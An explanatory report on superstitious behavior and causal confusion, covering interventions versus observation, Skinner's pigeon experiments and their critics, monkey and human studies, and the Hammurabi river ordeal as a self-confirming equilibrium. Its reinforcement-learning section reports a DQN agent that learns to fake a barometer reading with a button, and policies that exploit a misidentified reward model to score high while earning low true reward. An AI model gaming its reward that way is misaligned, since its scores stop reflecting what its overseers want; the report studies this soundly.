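# Superstitious behavior and causal confusion in learned policies

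## Correlation, cause and intervention

Superstitious behavior is behavior that an animal or a person keeps up because reward has followed it, although the behavior does not cause the reward. Causal confusion is the corresponding mistake in a trained system, which relies on a feature that accompanied the right action during training but is no reason for that action. A learner can make either mistake and still predict very well. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (2020) gives the example of a sound that comes before sunrise. Someone who hears it every morning can predict the sunrise without error while believing that the sound causes it. The false belief causes no trouble until the sound is absent one morning, or until someone makes the sound at midnight to bring on the sunrise.

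A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions from what it observes. This report concerns policies that are learned rather than written by hand. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent acts and receives a *reward*, such as points in a game or a judge's score, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. In *imitation learning*, the agent learns from records of what an expert observed and did. The simplest version, *behavioral cloning*, trains a policy to predict the expert's actions from the expert's observations, much as a program might be trained to predict house prices.

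*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) divides what an expert sees into the causes of the expert's actions and *nuisance variables*, which only correlate with those actions. An example of a nuisance variable is a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that relies on a nuisance variable can score well even on records not used in training, because the correlation holds there too. It runs into trouble under *distribution shift*, when the situations it meets in use differ from those in training. (Statisticians call this covariate shift when only the inputs change.) A cloned policy causes some of this shift itself, because its own actions determine what it sees next once it takes over from the expert.

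### A barometer and a storm

Suppose that somebody keeps a weather diary for 100 days. A weather front passes on 30 of them. The barometer reads low on exactly those 30 days and high on the other 70. Storms break on 24 of the front days and on no others. Going by the diary, then, the chance of a storm on a day with a low reading is 24 in 30:

P(storm | low) = 0.8

That is a useful forecast, and a person who fetches an umbrella when the needle drops is behaving sensibly. Now let the same person take hold of the needle every morning and force it down, whatever the sky looks like. Fronts still pass on 30 days in 100, and storms still break on 24 of those. The needle is low on every day, so a low reading no longer picks out the stormy ones:

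P(storm | do(low)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.24

This is the overall rate of storms. Forcing the needle up also gives 0.24, although the diary has no storms on days with a high reading.

To *intervene* on a variable is to set it from outside, so that its usual causes no longer fix it, and do(X) is the notation for that. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, a paper that dates from 1994, starts from the same instrument. Ordinary probability theory has one way of taking in the news that the barometer stands at some value, and it makes no difference whether the speaker read the dial or moved it. Yet the two reports plainly differ in what they tell anyone about an incoming storm. Pearl's remedy is to treat the world as a collection of separate mechanisms, of which an action overrules one and leaves the rest alone. In the diary, the probability of any particular kind of day is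 a product of three factors:

P(front) × P(reading | front) × P(storm | front)

Forcing the needle removes the middle factor and leaves the other two unchanged, and those two give the 0.24. Reading the dial keeps all three factors, so a low reading is evidence of a front. The front is a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate although neither causes the other.

Besides making a useless action look useful, this mistake can make the worse of two actions look like the better one. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a clinic whose doctors give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and another to everybody else. In a version of their example, the first treatment would cure the youngest 40 percent of all patients and the second only the youngest 20 percent. The recorded recovery rate is zero for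 the first treatment, since only people too old to benefit receive it, and 25 percent for the second. A program that learned from those records without knowing the patients' ages would choose the second treatment for everyone and cure half as many people as it would have with the first.

### What passive records leave open

A longer diary would not show whether the low needle causes storms. Suppose, as a rival account of the same 100 days, that fronts push the needle down and the low needle then causes a storm four times in five. The needle would still be low on the 30 front days, and storms would still break on 24 of them. A diary of a million days would contain the same proportions under either account. The order of events does not help, because the needle drops before the storm breaks in both. Recording fronts in the diary does not help either, because the needle is low on exactly the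 days with a front. The two accounts differ only in what would happen if somebody moved the needle. Under the rival account, forcing it down every day would bring storms on 80 days in 100, and holding it up would prevent them all.

The example is extreme because its correlation is perfect, but the difficulty is general. According to the summary in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Bareinboim and another group of colleagues proved in 2022 that observational data leave the effects of interventions underdetermined for almost all causal models. Inferring those effects therefore requires assumptions. Someone who already knows which variables act on which can often use Pearl's rules to work out the effect of an intervention from observational data alone. Weaker knowledge sometimes suffices. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*,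 Ibeling and Icard (2021) point out that observation can identify every causal model within a class that excludes hidden common causes and allows only linear effects with non-Gaussian noise. Once hidden common causes are possible, observation alone never determines the model. Their own theorem concerns the further step from experiments to claims about what would have happened otherwise, and they conclude from it that statistics cannot verify assumptions strong enough to license causal inferences.

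Experiments sometimes occur naturally. If the needle had jammed on a few calm days, the diary would contain low readings without fronts, and a reader could check whether storms followed. The reader would still have to assume, without evidence from the diary, that whatever jammed the needle had nothing to do with storms, though this is a modest assumption.

Setting the barometer's needle by hand reveals much more about cause than watching it does. Ortega (2014), in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, imagines an extraterrestrial visitor who cannot tell whether the weather moves the barometer or the barometer moves the weather, and who gives each hypothesis a probability of one half. Watching the two together, however long it lasts, leaves these probabilities unchanged because both hypotheses predict the same observations. But if the visitor sets the barometer and then sees the weather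 that usually goes with the opposite reading, the probability that weather is the cause rises to two thirds. The evidence accumulates faster with the diary's numbers. A storm fails to follow a forced low reading 76 percent of the time if the needle has no effect on the weather, and 20 percent of the time if it is the cause. If someone forced the needle down on three days in a row and no storm followed, an observer who started at even odds would become about 98 percent confident that the needle has no effect. Larger systems of variables need more experiments, and there are theorems on how many, but intervention has the same advantage over observation.

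### Action, situation, teacher

Three targets of intervention matter in learning: the agent's own action, the situation it faces, and the teacher or reward used to evaluate it. Some of the disagreement over whether machines that learn by doing are immune to causal error comes from failing to distinguish them.

A policy that only imitates can go wrong as soon as it starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a small puzzle. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's records, without access to what the expert knew, learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always gets the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random. If it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it takes the choice as proof of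 where the prize is and predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it picked, when the true chance is one half. The fix is to treat the model's choice as an intervention, written do(choice), so that the choice affects what happens afterwards but carries no information about which box holds the prize.

Reinforcement learning avoids this delusion because its standard mathematics treats actions as interventions. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) ask in *Causal Machine Learning* whether reinforcement learning is already causal, and their short answer is yes. They are right about actions, because an agent that explores can try different actions and observe the results, which a learner that has only records cannot do.

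A learner can vary its actions without varying its situation. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Daylight does not cause the traffic, but the two are correlated because of the sun and people's daily routines, which the car usually does not observe. However the car varies its steering, acceleration and braking, the busy roads it meets will all be bright. Its policy may therefore come to depend on brightness instead of traffic, and trying different driving actions will not expose the error. The policy then fails when a special event fills the roads at night.

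An agent that can intervene in its environment can still mistake correlation for cause. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a simulated dog in Scotland whose goal is to walk in the sun without its coat. The dog can see a barometer, which is right nine times in ten, and can press a button that sets the reading to high. The best plan is to wait for a genuine high reading and then go out. Ashton trained two standard algorithms, DQN and A2C, ten times each with the true air pressure hidden. DQN learns from a store of past experience. In all ten runs it learned to press the button whenever the reading was low and then walk out coatless, as if pressing the button made the sun come out. A2C learns only from *on-policy data*, the experience that its current policy produces, and it never learned to do this. Its average reward was 4.15, against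 2.05 for DQN. When Ashton let the agents see the pressure itself, DQN found the best plan every time.

DQN had intervened on the barometer many times, so a shortage of interventions cannot explain the result. Ashton suspects the cause is its store of experience, which did not record whether a high reading had followed a press of the button. Walks after real high readings and walks after forced ones were therefore stored together without distinction. The conjecture is plausible, but he did not test it separately, and two algorithms on one toy problem cannot show that on-policy learning is safe in general. Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Resolving Causal Confusion*, find that many reinforcement learning algorithms, including some with formal guarantees of good performance, fall into causal confusion when they explore too little.

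In many systems the reward comes from a *reward model*, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of behaviors so that it can stand in for human judgment. This model can mistake something that merely correlates with what people liked for the thing they liked. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that irrelevant features, noise in the stated preferences and incomplete observation all make this worse. A policy that maximizes the learned reward then moves into situations that the reward model's training never covered, where it gets high scores but low true reward. More exploration by the policy doesn't help if the same reward model scores the results. Someone has to change how behavior is scored, by rewarding something else, withholding reward for a while, or going back to the people whose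 judgment the model was supposed to copy.

### What it means for a policy to believe something

Saying that DQN "believed" the button would bring sunshine is convenient, and it need not imply any inner conviction. The word describes a disposition, something the policy would do if circumstances were different, which an intervention can reveal. This usage has precedent in the theory of subjective probability. Ortega notes that Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage, who helped found the modern theory, held that one can infer a person's degrees of belief from their actions.

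Suppose two householders with the weather diary both fetch an umbrella on the same days, one because a front appears in the sky and the other because the barometer needle drops. Their behavior is identical on all 100 days, so studying those days can't show which cue each one follows. What causes a policy's actions is also a causal question, and passive records can't settle it, just as they can't settle what causes the storm. An intervention can separate the two householders. If someone pushes the needle down under a clear sky, only the second fetches an umbrella.

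That test shows reliance on the needle, which is weaker than a belief that the needle causes the weather. The second householder may know how barometers work and simply not have noticed the hand on the dial. Testing for the stronger belief would require offering the householder control of the needle and seeing whether they hold it up on the morning of a picnic. Ashton's button offered that kind of control. For most trained policies only the weaker test is available, and it is usually enough, because a policy that relies on the wrong feature will fail when that feature stops matching the right one, whatever the policy believes.

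An intervention can expose such a disposition without correcting it. An experimenter who pushes the needle down learns something about the householder, but the householder learns something only by noticing the dry umbrella at the end of the day. Similarly, a policy changes only if the outcome is used in further training. Keeping the diary, for however long, would not have exposed or corrected the disposition, because the weather doesn't cause anyone to touch the barometer. When a learner does get over a false belief about causes, some person or process has changed the right variable at a time when the learner could learn from the result, and an account of each case should identify who or what did so.

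## Skinner's pigeons

The most famous case of superstitious behavior comes from the American psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*. Skinner kept pigeons hungry, at 75 percent of their well-fed weight, and put them in a cage for a few minutes a day. Regardless of what the birds did, a clock swung a food hopper into reach at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, and held it there for five seconds.

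Six of the eight birds nevertheless developed a ritual so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted it. One bird turned counterclockwise around the cage two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and a third tossed its head as though lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies from side to side, and one made pecking or brushing movements toward the floor without touching it. Skinner had not seen these movements to any noticeable extent before the feedings began. Once a ritual had formed, the bird typically repeated it five or six times in 15 seconds.

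Intervals of one minute were much less effective at starting a ritual, but an established ritual could persist with less frequent feeding. One bird kept responding at a high rate with two minutes between feedings. Another, fed once a minute for many hours, gradually changed its ritual from a sharp turn of the head to a hop from the right foot to the left. Skinner put this bird on a device that recorded each hop. The bird paused after every meal, began hopping 10 to 20 seconds later and continued until the next meal.

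Then he turned off the clock. The bird hopped more than 10,000 times before the hopping almost stopped, a fading that psychologists call *extinction*. When he restarted the clock, still without regard to what the bird was doing, the hopping returned. He extinguished it again and restarted the clock, and this time the bird started walking about the cage and never went back to hopping.

Skinner's report is casual by later standards. It omits the number of sessions and how closely each response preceded the food, as Steele (2019) points out in the encyclopedia entry *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*. Skinner also printed a mechanical record for only one bird, the one that hopped.

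### How a coincidence could build a ritual

Skinner explained the behavior by the timing of the food alone. Food strengthens whatever behavior it follows, so if the hopper happens to appear while a hungry bird is turning, the bird will turn more often. It is then more likely to be turning when the hopper next appears, which would strengthen the turning again. This is called *accidental reinforcement*.

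A toy calculation shows how fast the loop can run. Suppose a bird has ten behaviors, each with a weight of 1, and divides its time among them in proportion to their weights. Each meal adds 5 to the weight of the behavior it interrupts. If the first meal interrupts a turn, turning rises from 10 percent of the bird's time to 6/15, or 40 percent. A second meal during a turn raises it to 55 percent, and a third to 64 percent. Another bird, whose first few meals happened to interrupt head tosses, would spend most of its time tossing its head instead.

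The calculation leaves out how a response weakens when no food follows it. A bird that performs its ritual five or six times per interval gets no food right after most of the performances, so the ritual lasts only if food strengthens it more than the unrewarded performances weaken it. Skinner explained that short intervals have an advantage because two seconds after a meal a pigeon is usually still near the hopper and doing one of a few things, while after ten seconds it may be anywhere. Quick meals are therefore more likely to follow the same behavior twice, and they leave less time for unrewarded repetitions.

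Skinner also conceded that the timing of the food is not completely independent of behavior. Setting the clock to 15 seconds in effect rewards whatever pigeons commonly do 15 seconds after eating. This turned out to matter, because if most pigeons do the same thing at that moment, their rituals should not differ much.

Skinner thought that people acquire rituals for changing their luck at cards in the same way. Training a language model can likewise reward useless reasoning steps because they happened to precede a right answer. If this mechanism alone shaped the pigeons' behavior, each bird's ritual would depend on chance, so the birds should differ, and a behavior should persist as long as food keeps following it.

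### The last seconds before food

Other laboratories soon repeated Skinner's observation, and his explanation was so plausible that few people investigated further for two decades. In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) fed four pigeons regardless of what they did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals that averaged 8 seconds, in daily sessions of 64 meals. Two more pigeons had to peck a lit key for their food. Simmelhag watched the birds and pressed buttons to record which of 16 behaviors each was showing. From these records, the researchers calculated how likely each behavior was at each second after a meal.

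Each of the four birds settled into a routine. Soon after a meal it might circle, flap its wings, peck at the floor or sidle along a wall, and these *interim activities* varied from bird to bird. The *terminal response* that followed usually lasted until the food arrived, and in all four birds it eventually became pecking at the wall that held the hopper. The birds that had to work for food showed much the same pattern, so a real connection between pecking and food made surprisingly little difference.

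The way the birds came to peck is even harder to explain by accidental reinforcement. Bird 49 had never been in an experiment before. During its first seven sessions, according to Steele, it had its head in the hopper opening for more than 90 percent of the last two seconds before food. It received about 450 meals in those sessions, so hardly any behavior could have been more closely associated with eating. Then, between the seventh and eighth sessions, the bird abruptly stopped doing this and began to peck the wall, which it had not done in earlier sessions. Pecking remained its terminal response for the next 66 sessions. Three of the four birds began with their heads in the hopper and then changed in this way. In the toy calculation, a behavior that had gone unreinforced for 450 meals in a row would occur less than once in 2,000 times and would have almost no chance of taking over.

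Staddon and Simmelhag saw a closer parallel in Ivan Pavlov's experiments, in which an animal responds to a signal for food much as it responds to food itself. For the pigeons, the signal is the time since the last meal. Food makes pigeons peck, so they also peck when food is due, just as a dog salivates before a meal without doing so to obtain it. Staddon and Simmelhag called this principle stimulus substitution and said it did not account for everything they had seen. They also suspected that Skinner had sometimes recorded interim activities, which can be far more striking than pecking but rarely occur right before food.

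Timberlake and Lucas, in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), ran nine experiments and argued against both explanations. Their first four pigeons received food every 15 seconds in a large chamber and behaved almost identically within two sessions. After eating, they often circled away, then returned to the hopper wall, where they stepped from side to side, bumped the wall with their breasts, scratched at it and swung or bobbed their heads. None of them pecked it. Several of Skinner's rituals are recognizable as parts of this shared routine.

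In their next experiment, Timberlake and Lucas used food to train two new birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then delivered food regardless of what the birds did. The birds were already performing their trained responses often, so food should have kept coinciding with those responses and sustained them. Instead, the responses declined rapidly, and the usual behavior at the hopper wall replaced them. Another group of birds went without food in the chamber for 12 sessions, until they stood nearly motionless. When free food resumed, they returned to their old routine, whereas Skinner's hopping bird had eventually switched to walking.

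Timberlake and Lucas also penalized the routine by withholding the next meal if a bird was close to the hopper at any time after the first three seconds of an interval. All four birds in this experiment developed the routine anyway. One soon began standing away from the hopper instead, two gradually shifted toward circling and bobbing in the middle of the chamber, and the fourth kept stepping and bobbing at the wall. Accidental reinforcement cannot explain why the behavior appeared, because food was withheld whenever it occurred.

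Moving the food changed the routine more than any of these rewards and penalties had. When the hopper was in the middle of the floor, two of four birds circled it with their heads toward the ground, as pigeons do when they search for scattered grain. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that food delivered at regular intervals triggers parts of the species' ordinary feeding behavior, and that the surroundings help determine which parts. The routine at the wall was harder to classify, though it somewhat resembled the way young pigeons beg for food.

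Results from other species support this reading. In *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) describe work by Fernandez and Timberlake in which ring-necked doves behaved much as pigeons do. Chickens on the same schedules did almost nothing but scratch and peck at the floor, as their wild counterparts do when foraging.

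### What is left of the superstition

In a passage from *Upon Further Reflection* that the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces, Skinner stood by his finding: "I am quite sure of my original observation." He had repeated it many times, often in front of an audience, by feeding a hungry pigeon every 20 seconds until it developed a ritual he could not have predicted.

Timberlake and Lucas accept that Skinner saw varied movements, since their own birds had individual styles. They suspect that he watched mostly in the early stages, when behavior may be more varied, and that he counted any movement that became more frequent, whether it came just after a meal or just before one. A lecture demonstration would have both weaknesses. Ono (1990), in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, doubts that the later studies replicate Skinner's, because they concentrate on birds whose behavior has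 already settled. Coincidence may well have more influence in the first few minutes than those studies could show.

Reward has some effect. After training, the birds that Timberlake and Lucas had taught to turn moved around more than those taught to peck, and three of the four birds that lost meals for approaching the hopper eventually approached it less. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (2023), cite experiments in which three earned rewards were enough to keep animals responding after the food became free. Such persistence seems uncommon, however. Ingvarsson and Fernandez review many experiments in which pecking fell once the food was free, often to almost nothing, and note that colored lights may have prompted the pecking in some experiments where it continued.

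*Predictable Peckers*, a letter in the APS Observer, makes a related objection. Experimenters can keep every pairing of response and reward and add free rewards in between, until reward is as likely without the response as with it. The animals then don't respond reliably, even though there are as many pairings as before. So at least some of the time, animals are sensitive to whether a response makes reward more likely.

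This evidence suggests that the pigeon's feeding repertoire produces and sustains most of the behavior, while the history of reward adjusts the details. If superstitious behavior is behavior that continues *because* reward has followed it, much of what Skinner's birds did probably doesn't qualify. Accidental reinforcement is still a coherent mechanism, and it will operate in any learner that credits whatever came before a reward. But pigeons waiting for grain are poor subjects for studying it, because they already have so many feeding behaviors.

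### Students and monkeys

People have no inborn routine for earning points on a counter. Ono (1987), in *Superstitious Behavior in Humans*, put 20 undergraduates in a booth with three levers and did not ask them to do anything in particular. Each student received free points, with a red lamp and a buzzer, either every 30 or 60 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 30 or 60 seconds. Three colored signals also appeared, with no consistent relation to the points or to anything the students did.

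Three of Ono's 20 students developed persistent superstitions. One made a few short pulls on a lever followed by long ones, and another touched many things in the booth. The third showed a bias in responding that Ono called sensory superstition. Most of the students showed no consistent superstition. The lever pulls look more like Skinner's mechanism than anything in the later pigeon studies does, but three in 20 is too few to suggest that free rewards regularly produce rituals. Ingvarsson and Fernandez add that people can invent a rule after one coincidence and then follow it, in which case the reward doesn't shape the behavior directly.

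The odds of forming a superstition change when people are trying to earn the reward. *The formation of superstitions in an uncontrollable environment* describes an experiment in which participants looked for keypress patterns that earned payments, although the payments did not depend on which keys they pressed. They tended to repeat a pattern after a win and change it after a loss. When rewards were frequent, this strategy left them with a small set of favorite patterns, which the loop in Skinner's account would also produce.

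Monkeys can be superstitious about something more abstract than a movement. Jin, Jensen and colleagues (*Superstitious learning of abstract order from random reinforcement*, 2022) showed three rhesus monkeys two pictures at a time and let them touch one. Some pairs came from a set of five pictures with a hidden ranking, and touching the higher-ranked picture always earned a drink. The other pairs came from a set of five with no ranking, and reward was random. The researchers mixed the two kinds of trial without any cue and used new pictures in each session. Each monkey saw only four pairs from each set during training, then all ten afterward.

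The monkeys learned the real rankings. They also chose among the unranked pictures as if those had a ranking, and applied this imaginary order to pairs they had not seen before. In half of the sessions, 20 per monkey, this did not reduce their rewards, because every unranked picture was equally likely to be rewarded. In the other 20, the experimenters penalized favoritism by making a picture more likely to be rewarded the longer a monkey had gone without choosing it. The monkeys then earned a reward on 46 percent of the unranked trials, compared with 78 percent of the ranked ones. That gap exaggerates how much the superstition reduced their rewards, since a monkey could learn the right answers only for the ranked set. The monkeys still had favorites, although weaker ones, and two of the three still applied their order to new pairs.

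Jin and colleagues tested Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the same task. Here the algorithm kept a running estimate of each picture's reward. The table shows the strength of the order each chooser imposed on the unranked pictures. Even random choices score above zero, because sorting them always produces some ranking.

| Chooser | Every picture equally likely to pay | Favorites less likely to pay |
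|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Q-learning | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Random choice | 0.17 | 0.17 |

With neutral rewards, accidental reinforcement from lucky streaks was enough to give Q-learning preferences about as strong as the monkeys'. Once the rewards counted against favorites, the algorithm lost its preferences but the monkeys did not. On the unranked pictures, they were just as likely to repeat a choice after a loss as after a win, so something other than the rewards was sustaining their order. Jin and colleagues think the monkeys may have generalized from the ranked pictures. All three had also spent between a month and several years on tasks with a real ranking. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it. If it is right, the monkeys resemble the pigeons at the hopper wall, because both brought a pattern with them and were slow to give it up.

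Brain recordings suggest that monkeys still register whether a set of pictures has a real order. *Single-Neuron Encoding of Learnability in the Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (2025) reports neurons whose activity before a trial's outcome indicated whether the pictures came from such a set.

### Standing still

A pigeon that believed its turning brought food could discover the mistake by standing still, because food comes at the end of every interval whatever the bird does. In the notation for interventions, P(food | do(turn)) and P(food | do(stand still)) are both 1 at that point. Suppose the bird initially thought it equally likely that turning made no difference and that food would come only half the time without a turn. If it then stood still for five intervals and was fed after each, it should be about 97 percent confident that turning makes no difference. With meals every 15 seconds,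 that takes 75 seconds.

Turning off the clock is a different experiment because it changes the food and leaves the response alone. A bird whose hops actually worked a feeder would have the same experience if someone unplugged the feeder. The 10,000 unrewarded hops suppressed the behavior but didn't teach the bird that the food had never depended on hopping. Unsurprisingly, free meals brought the hopping back.

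The more often a bird performs a ritual, the fewer chances it has to learn that food also comes without it. If it is turning just before 95 meals out of 100, it can learn what happens when it doesn't turn only from the other five. People create the same problem for themselves. Matute and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, point out that someone who is free to act can produce coincidences by acting often, and give rain dances as an example. The more often a tribe dances, the more often rain will follow a dance. Instructions that give people a different goal can partly change how often they act.

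Skinner noted that the ritual persisted even though food sometimes arrived when the bird had not just performed it. This follows from his account, because a learner that only strengthens whatever came before the food does not compare turning with not turning. If the food comes while the bird is standing still, standing still is strengthened, and may become a superstition too.

Pigeons can often tell whether they caused an event. Gomes-Ng and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment by Peter Killeen in which a key light went out, sometimes because the pigeon had pecked it and sometimes on its own. The birds then pecked one of two side keys to report whether they had caused the change, and they were right 80 to 90 percent of the time. When one answer brought more reward, they favored it. In their own version with six pigeons, Gomes-Ng and colleagues found that the birds were most accurate when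 the event was a change in the light and least accurate when it was a delivery of food, the event that matters most to them.

The bird also has little reason to try standing still. Turning takes almost no effort, and as far as a hungry pigeon can tell, standing still might make it miss a meal. The same reasoning could stop even a perfectly rational learner from testing a false belief, and it may be why Hammurabi's river ordeal lasted.

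## The river ordeal in Hammurabi's code

Around 1770 BCE, the scribes of King Hammurabi of Babylon inscribed almost 300 laws on stone monuments. The second law covers accusations of witchcraft that the accuser cannot prove. In Sasson's translation (*From Babylon to Jerusalem*, 2022), the accused must plunge into the river, which the Babylonians regarded as a god. If the accused drowns, the accuser takes the accused's estate. If the accused survives, the accuser must die and the accused takes the accuser's estate.

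The ordeal was already centuries old by Hammurabi's time. According to Töyräänvuori's *Trial by Water through the Ages* (2021), courts used it as a last resort when they had no credible witnesses. So people who could draft laws and run courts believed for centuries that the guilty were more likely to drown than the innocent.

In *Superstition and Rational Learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) ask how such a belief could survive among people who learn rationally from experience. They also ask why a ruler who could persuade the public of it would use a river at all. The ruler could instead announce that lightning kills criminals. If people believed it, this would deter crime just as well, without accusers or judges.

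### A game of crime and accusation

The game has two players, a suspect and an accuser. The suspect chooses whether to commit a crime. If the suspect doesn't commit one, the game ends and both players get nothing. If the suspect does, the accuser either names the criminal or lies and names somebody else. The person named goes into the river and is equally likely to drown whether guilty or innocent. If that person survives, the accuser receives the penalty.

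Suppose that 60 percent of people drown and that the penalty costs either player 10 points. A crime is worth 2 points to the criminal, and a false accusation is worth 2 points to the accuser. A criminal facing an honest accuser can expect 2 − 0.6 × 10 = −4 points, so crime doesn't pay as long as accusers are honest. The accuser's prospects depend on whether the river really spares the innocent:

| Accuser's choice | Average result if the river always spares the innocent | Actual average result |
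|---|---|---|
| Name the criminal | −4 | −4 |
| Name somebody else | −8 | −2 |

Lying is actually 2 points better than telling the truth, but an accuser who trusts the river thinks lying is 4 points worse, so accusers are honest. Suspects expect this and commit no crimes. Nobody goes into the river, so nothing contradicts the belief in it.

This is a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which each player acts in the best way given their beliefs. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens, but may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. A Nash equilibrium also requires players to be right about the consequences of changing their own actions. Levine's book *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* gives the example of a government that wrongly believes low inflation causes high unemployment, which it dislikes even more than inflation. The government therefore keeps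 inflation high and never sees the evidence that it is wrong.

### One step or two

The lightning rule would be self-confirming too if nobody ever committed a crime, but in Fudenberg and Levine's model young people do. They start with strong but not absolute faith in what their elders taught them. Because they expect to live a long time and care about the future, it is worth committing a few crimes early to see what happens. They learn that lightning strikes criminals no more often than anyone else, so they keep committing crimes.

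Under the river rule, young people also try crime, but honest accusers name them and many of them drown. The survivors learn that crime is not worth committing, which is true as long as accusers are honest. To allow for the deaths, Fudenberg and Levine suggest thinking of each player as a family or gang that remembers what happened to its members. The false belief is about what happens to accusers who lie, and an accuser can test it only after someone else commits a crime. Crime is rare, so an accuser may get only one such chance in a lifetime, and one who got away with a lie would probably never be able to use the discovery.

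A step in their theory is a departure from what people normally do. Testing the belief about lightning takes one step, committing a crime. Testing the belief about the river takes two, a crime and then a false accusation, and the accuser doesn't control whether the crime takes place. This is why the false belief about the river can last longer.

The river is essential. If the court punished whomever the accuser named, accusers would know that lying was safe and would lie whenever a crime gave them the chance. Criminals would soon learn that they could get away with their crimes. An earlier draft, *Steady State Learning and the Code of Hammurabi* (2004), concludes that Hammurabi's law "uses the greatest amount of superstition consistent with patient rational learning."

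The proof also indicates how rare the opportunities must be. Suppose people value a payoff in the next period at a fraction δ of the same payoff now. An accuser will not experiment if they believe the chance of having to make an accusation in any period is small compared with (1 − δ)², which is one in 10,000 when δ = 0.99.

### The price of a test

A simpler example shows how much reward a learner can lose by testing an option. Suppose a familiar option gives a reward of 0.5 every round. An untried option gives either 0.9 or 0.2 every round, and one trial reveals which. The learner believes there is a 0.1 probability that the untried option gives 0.9.

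The trial's expected reward is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, which is 0.23 less than the familiar option's. If the untried option is better, the learner switches to it and gains 0.4 in every later round. The learner gives this a one in ten chance, so the expected gain is 0.04 a round. Making up the initial loss takes 0.23/0.04 = 5.75 rounds, so the trial is worthwhile only if at least six more rounds follow.

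Now suppose that the learner believes the probability of 0.9 is only 0.01. The trial costs 0.293 and gains 0.004 a round, so it takes 74 rounds to pay. At a probability of 0.001 it takes 749. If q is the believed probability that the untried option is better, the number of later rounds must exceed

0.75/q − 1.75

When q is small, dividing it by ten multiplies the required number of rounds by about ten. This calculation depends on the learner's opinion of the untried option, not on the option's true quality. A rational learner therefore tests its confident errors the least, and so does an AI system if training has made it explore less.

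Long gaps between opportunities make a test even less attractive. Suppose a learner will live forever but values next month's payoff at 99 percent of the same payoff this month. If q is 0.1, the test is worthwhile as long as the choice comes up at least once every 15 months, but if q is 0.01, the choice has to come up every month. A pigeon fed every 15 seconds would risk only a few meals by trying to stand still, while a false accuser would risk death for information that might never be useful again.

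### Early bad luck

The accuser's false belief came from upbringing, but a learner's own experience can also create errors that last for the same reason. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes the *hot stove effect*, a bias against options that at first seem worse than they are. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark, retold in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, that after jumping on a hot stove, a cat will never jump on a stove again, even a cold one.

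*The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) uses the more ordinary example of restaurants. Suppose one restaurant serves a good meal six times in ten and another four times in ten, and a diner wants to eat only at places that are good more than half the time. The better restaurant will disappoint 40 percent of its first-time diners, and those who never return won't find out that they were unlucky. The worse restaurant will please 40 percent of its first-time diners, but they will return and eventually learn that it is not very good. Early bad luck can therefore cause a more lasting error than early good luck.

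The bias can arise even when the learner never avoids an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who samples an option twice, where payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the first two payoffs average more than zero, the learner takes ten more samples, and otherwise only one more. The learner then averages all the payoffs. This estimate is −0.141 on average and falls below zero 58.7 percent of the time, because bad starts get less correction than good ones. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more samples bring the expected estimate down to 1/6, but if they average −1, one more sample brings it up only to −2/3.

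Even ideal Bayesian learners, who account for the number of samples, show some of this effect. Their estimates are correct on average across many options, but more than half of the estimates fall below that average. The bias disappears if sampling continues long enough. Denrell and March find that learning more slowly or remembering less reliably also reduces it, but such learners are more likely to stay with options that really are bad.

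The hot stove effect preserves only errors of pessimism. Many superstitions look optimistic, but people keep up a ritual because they are pessimistic about going without it. Likewise, the Babylonian accuser was too pessimistic about lying and never tried it.

### A cheap false alarm

Natural selection can also favor acting on associations that are usually false. Mills (2011), in *Evolutionary Reasons For Believing In Luck*, describes models that the biologists Foster and Kokko published in 2009. A mouse hears a rustle and dives underground, although the sound may be only the wind. In its simplest form, their condition for selection to favor diving is

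p × b > c

Here p is the probability that the rustle comes from a cat, b is the benefit of diving when it does, and c is the loss from a dive. If b is 100 times c, diving is worthwhile as long as more than one rustle in a hundred comes from a cat. If two in a hundred do, a mouse that dives at all hundred gains 200c and loses 100c, even though 98 of the dives are unnecessary.

Selection can even favor reacting to a sound that never signals danger, if the mouse cannot distinguish it from one that sometimes does. Suppose half of all rustles come from the grass, where a cat causes one in 20, and half from tree branches, where a cat causes none. A cat then causes one in 40 of all rustles, and the mouse is still better off diving underground at every rustle than ignoring them all. A mouse that could tell the sounds apart would do better, but a mouse that is already underground has little chance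 to find out what made the noise.

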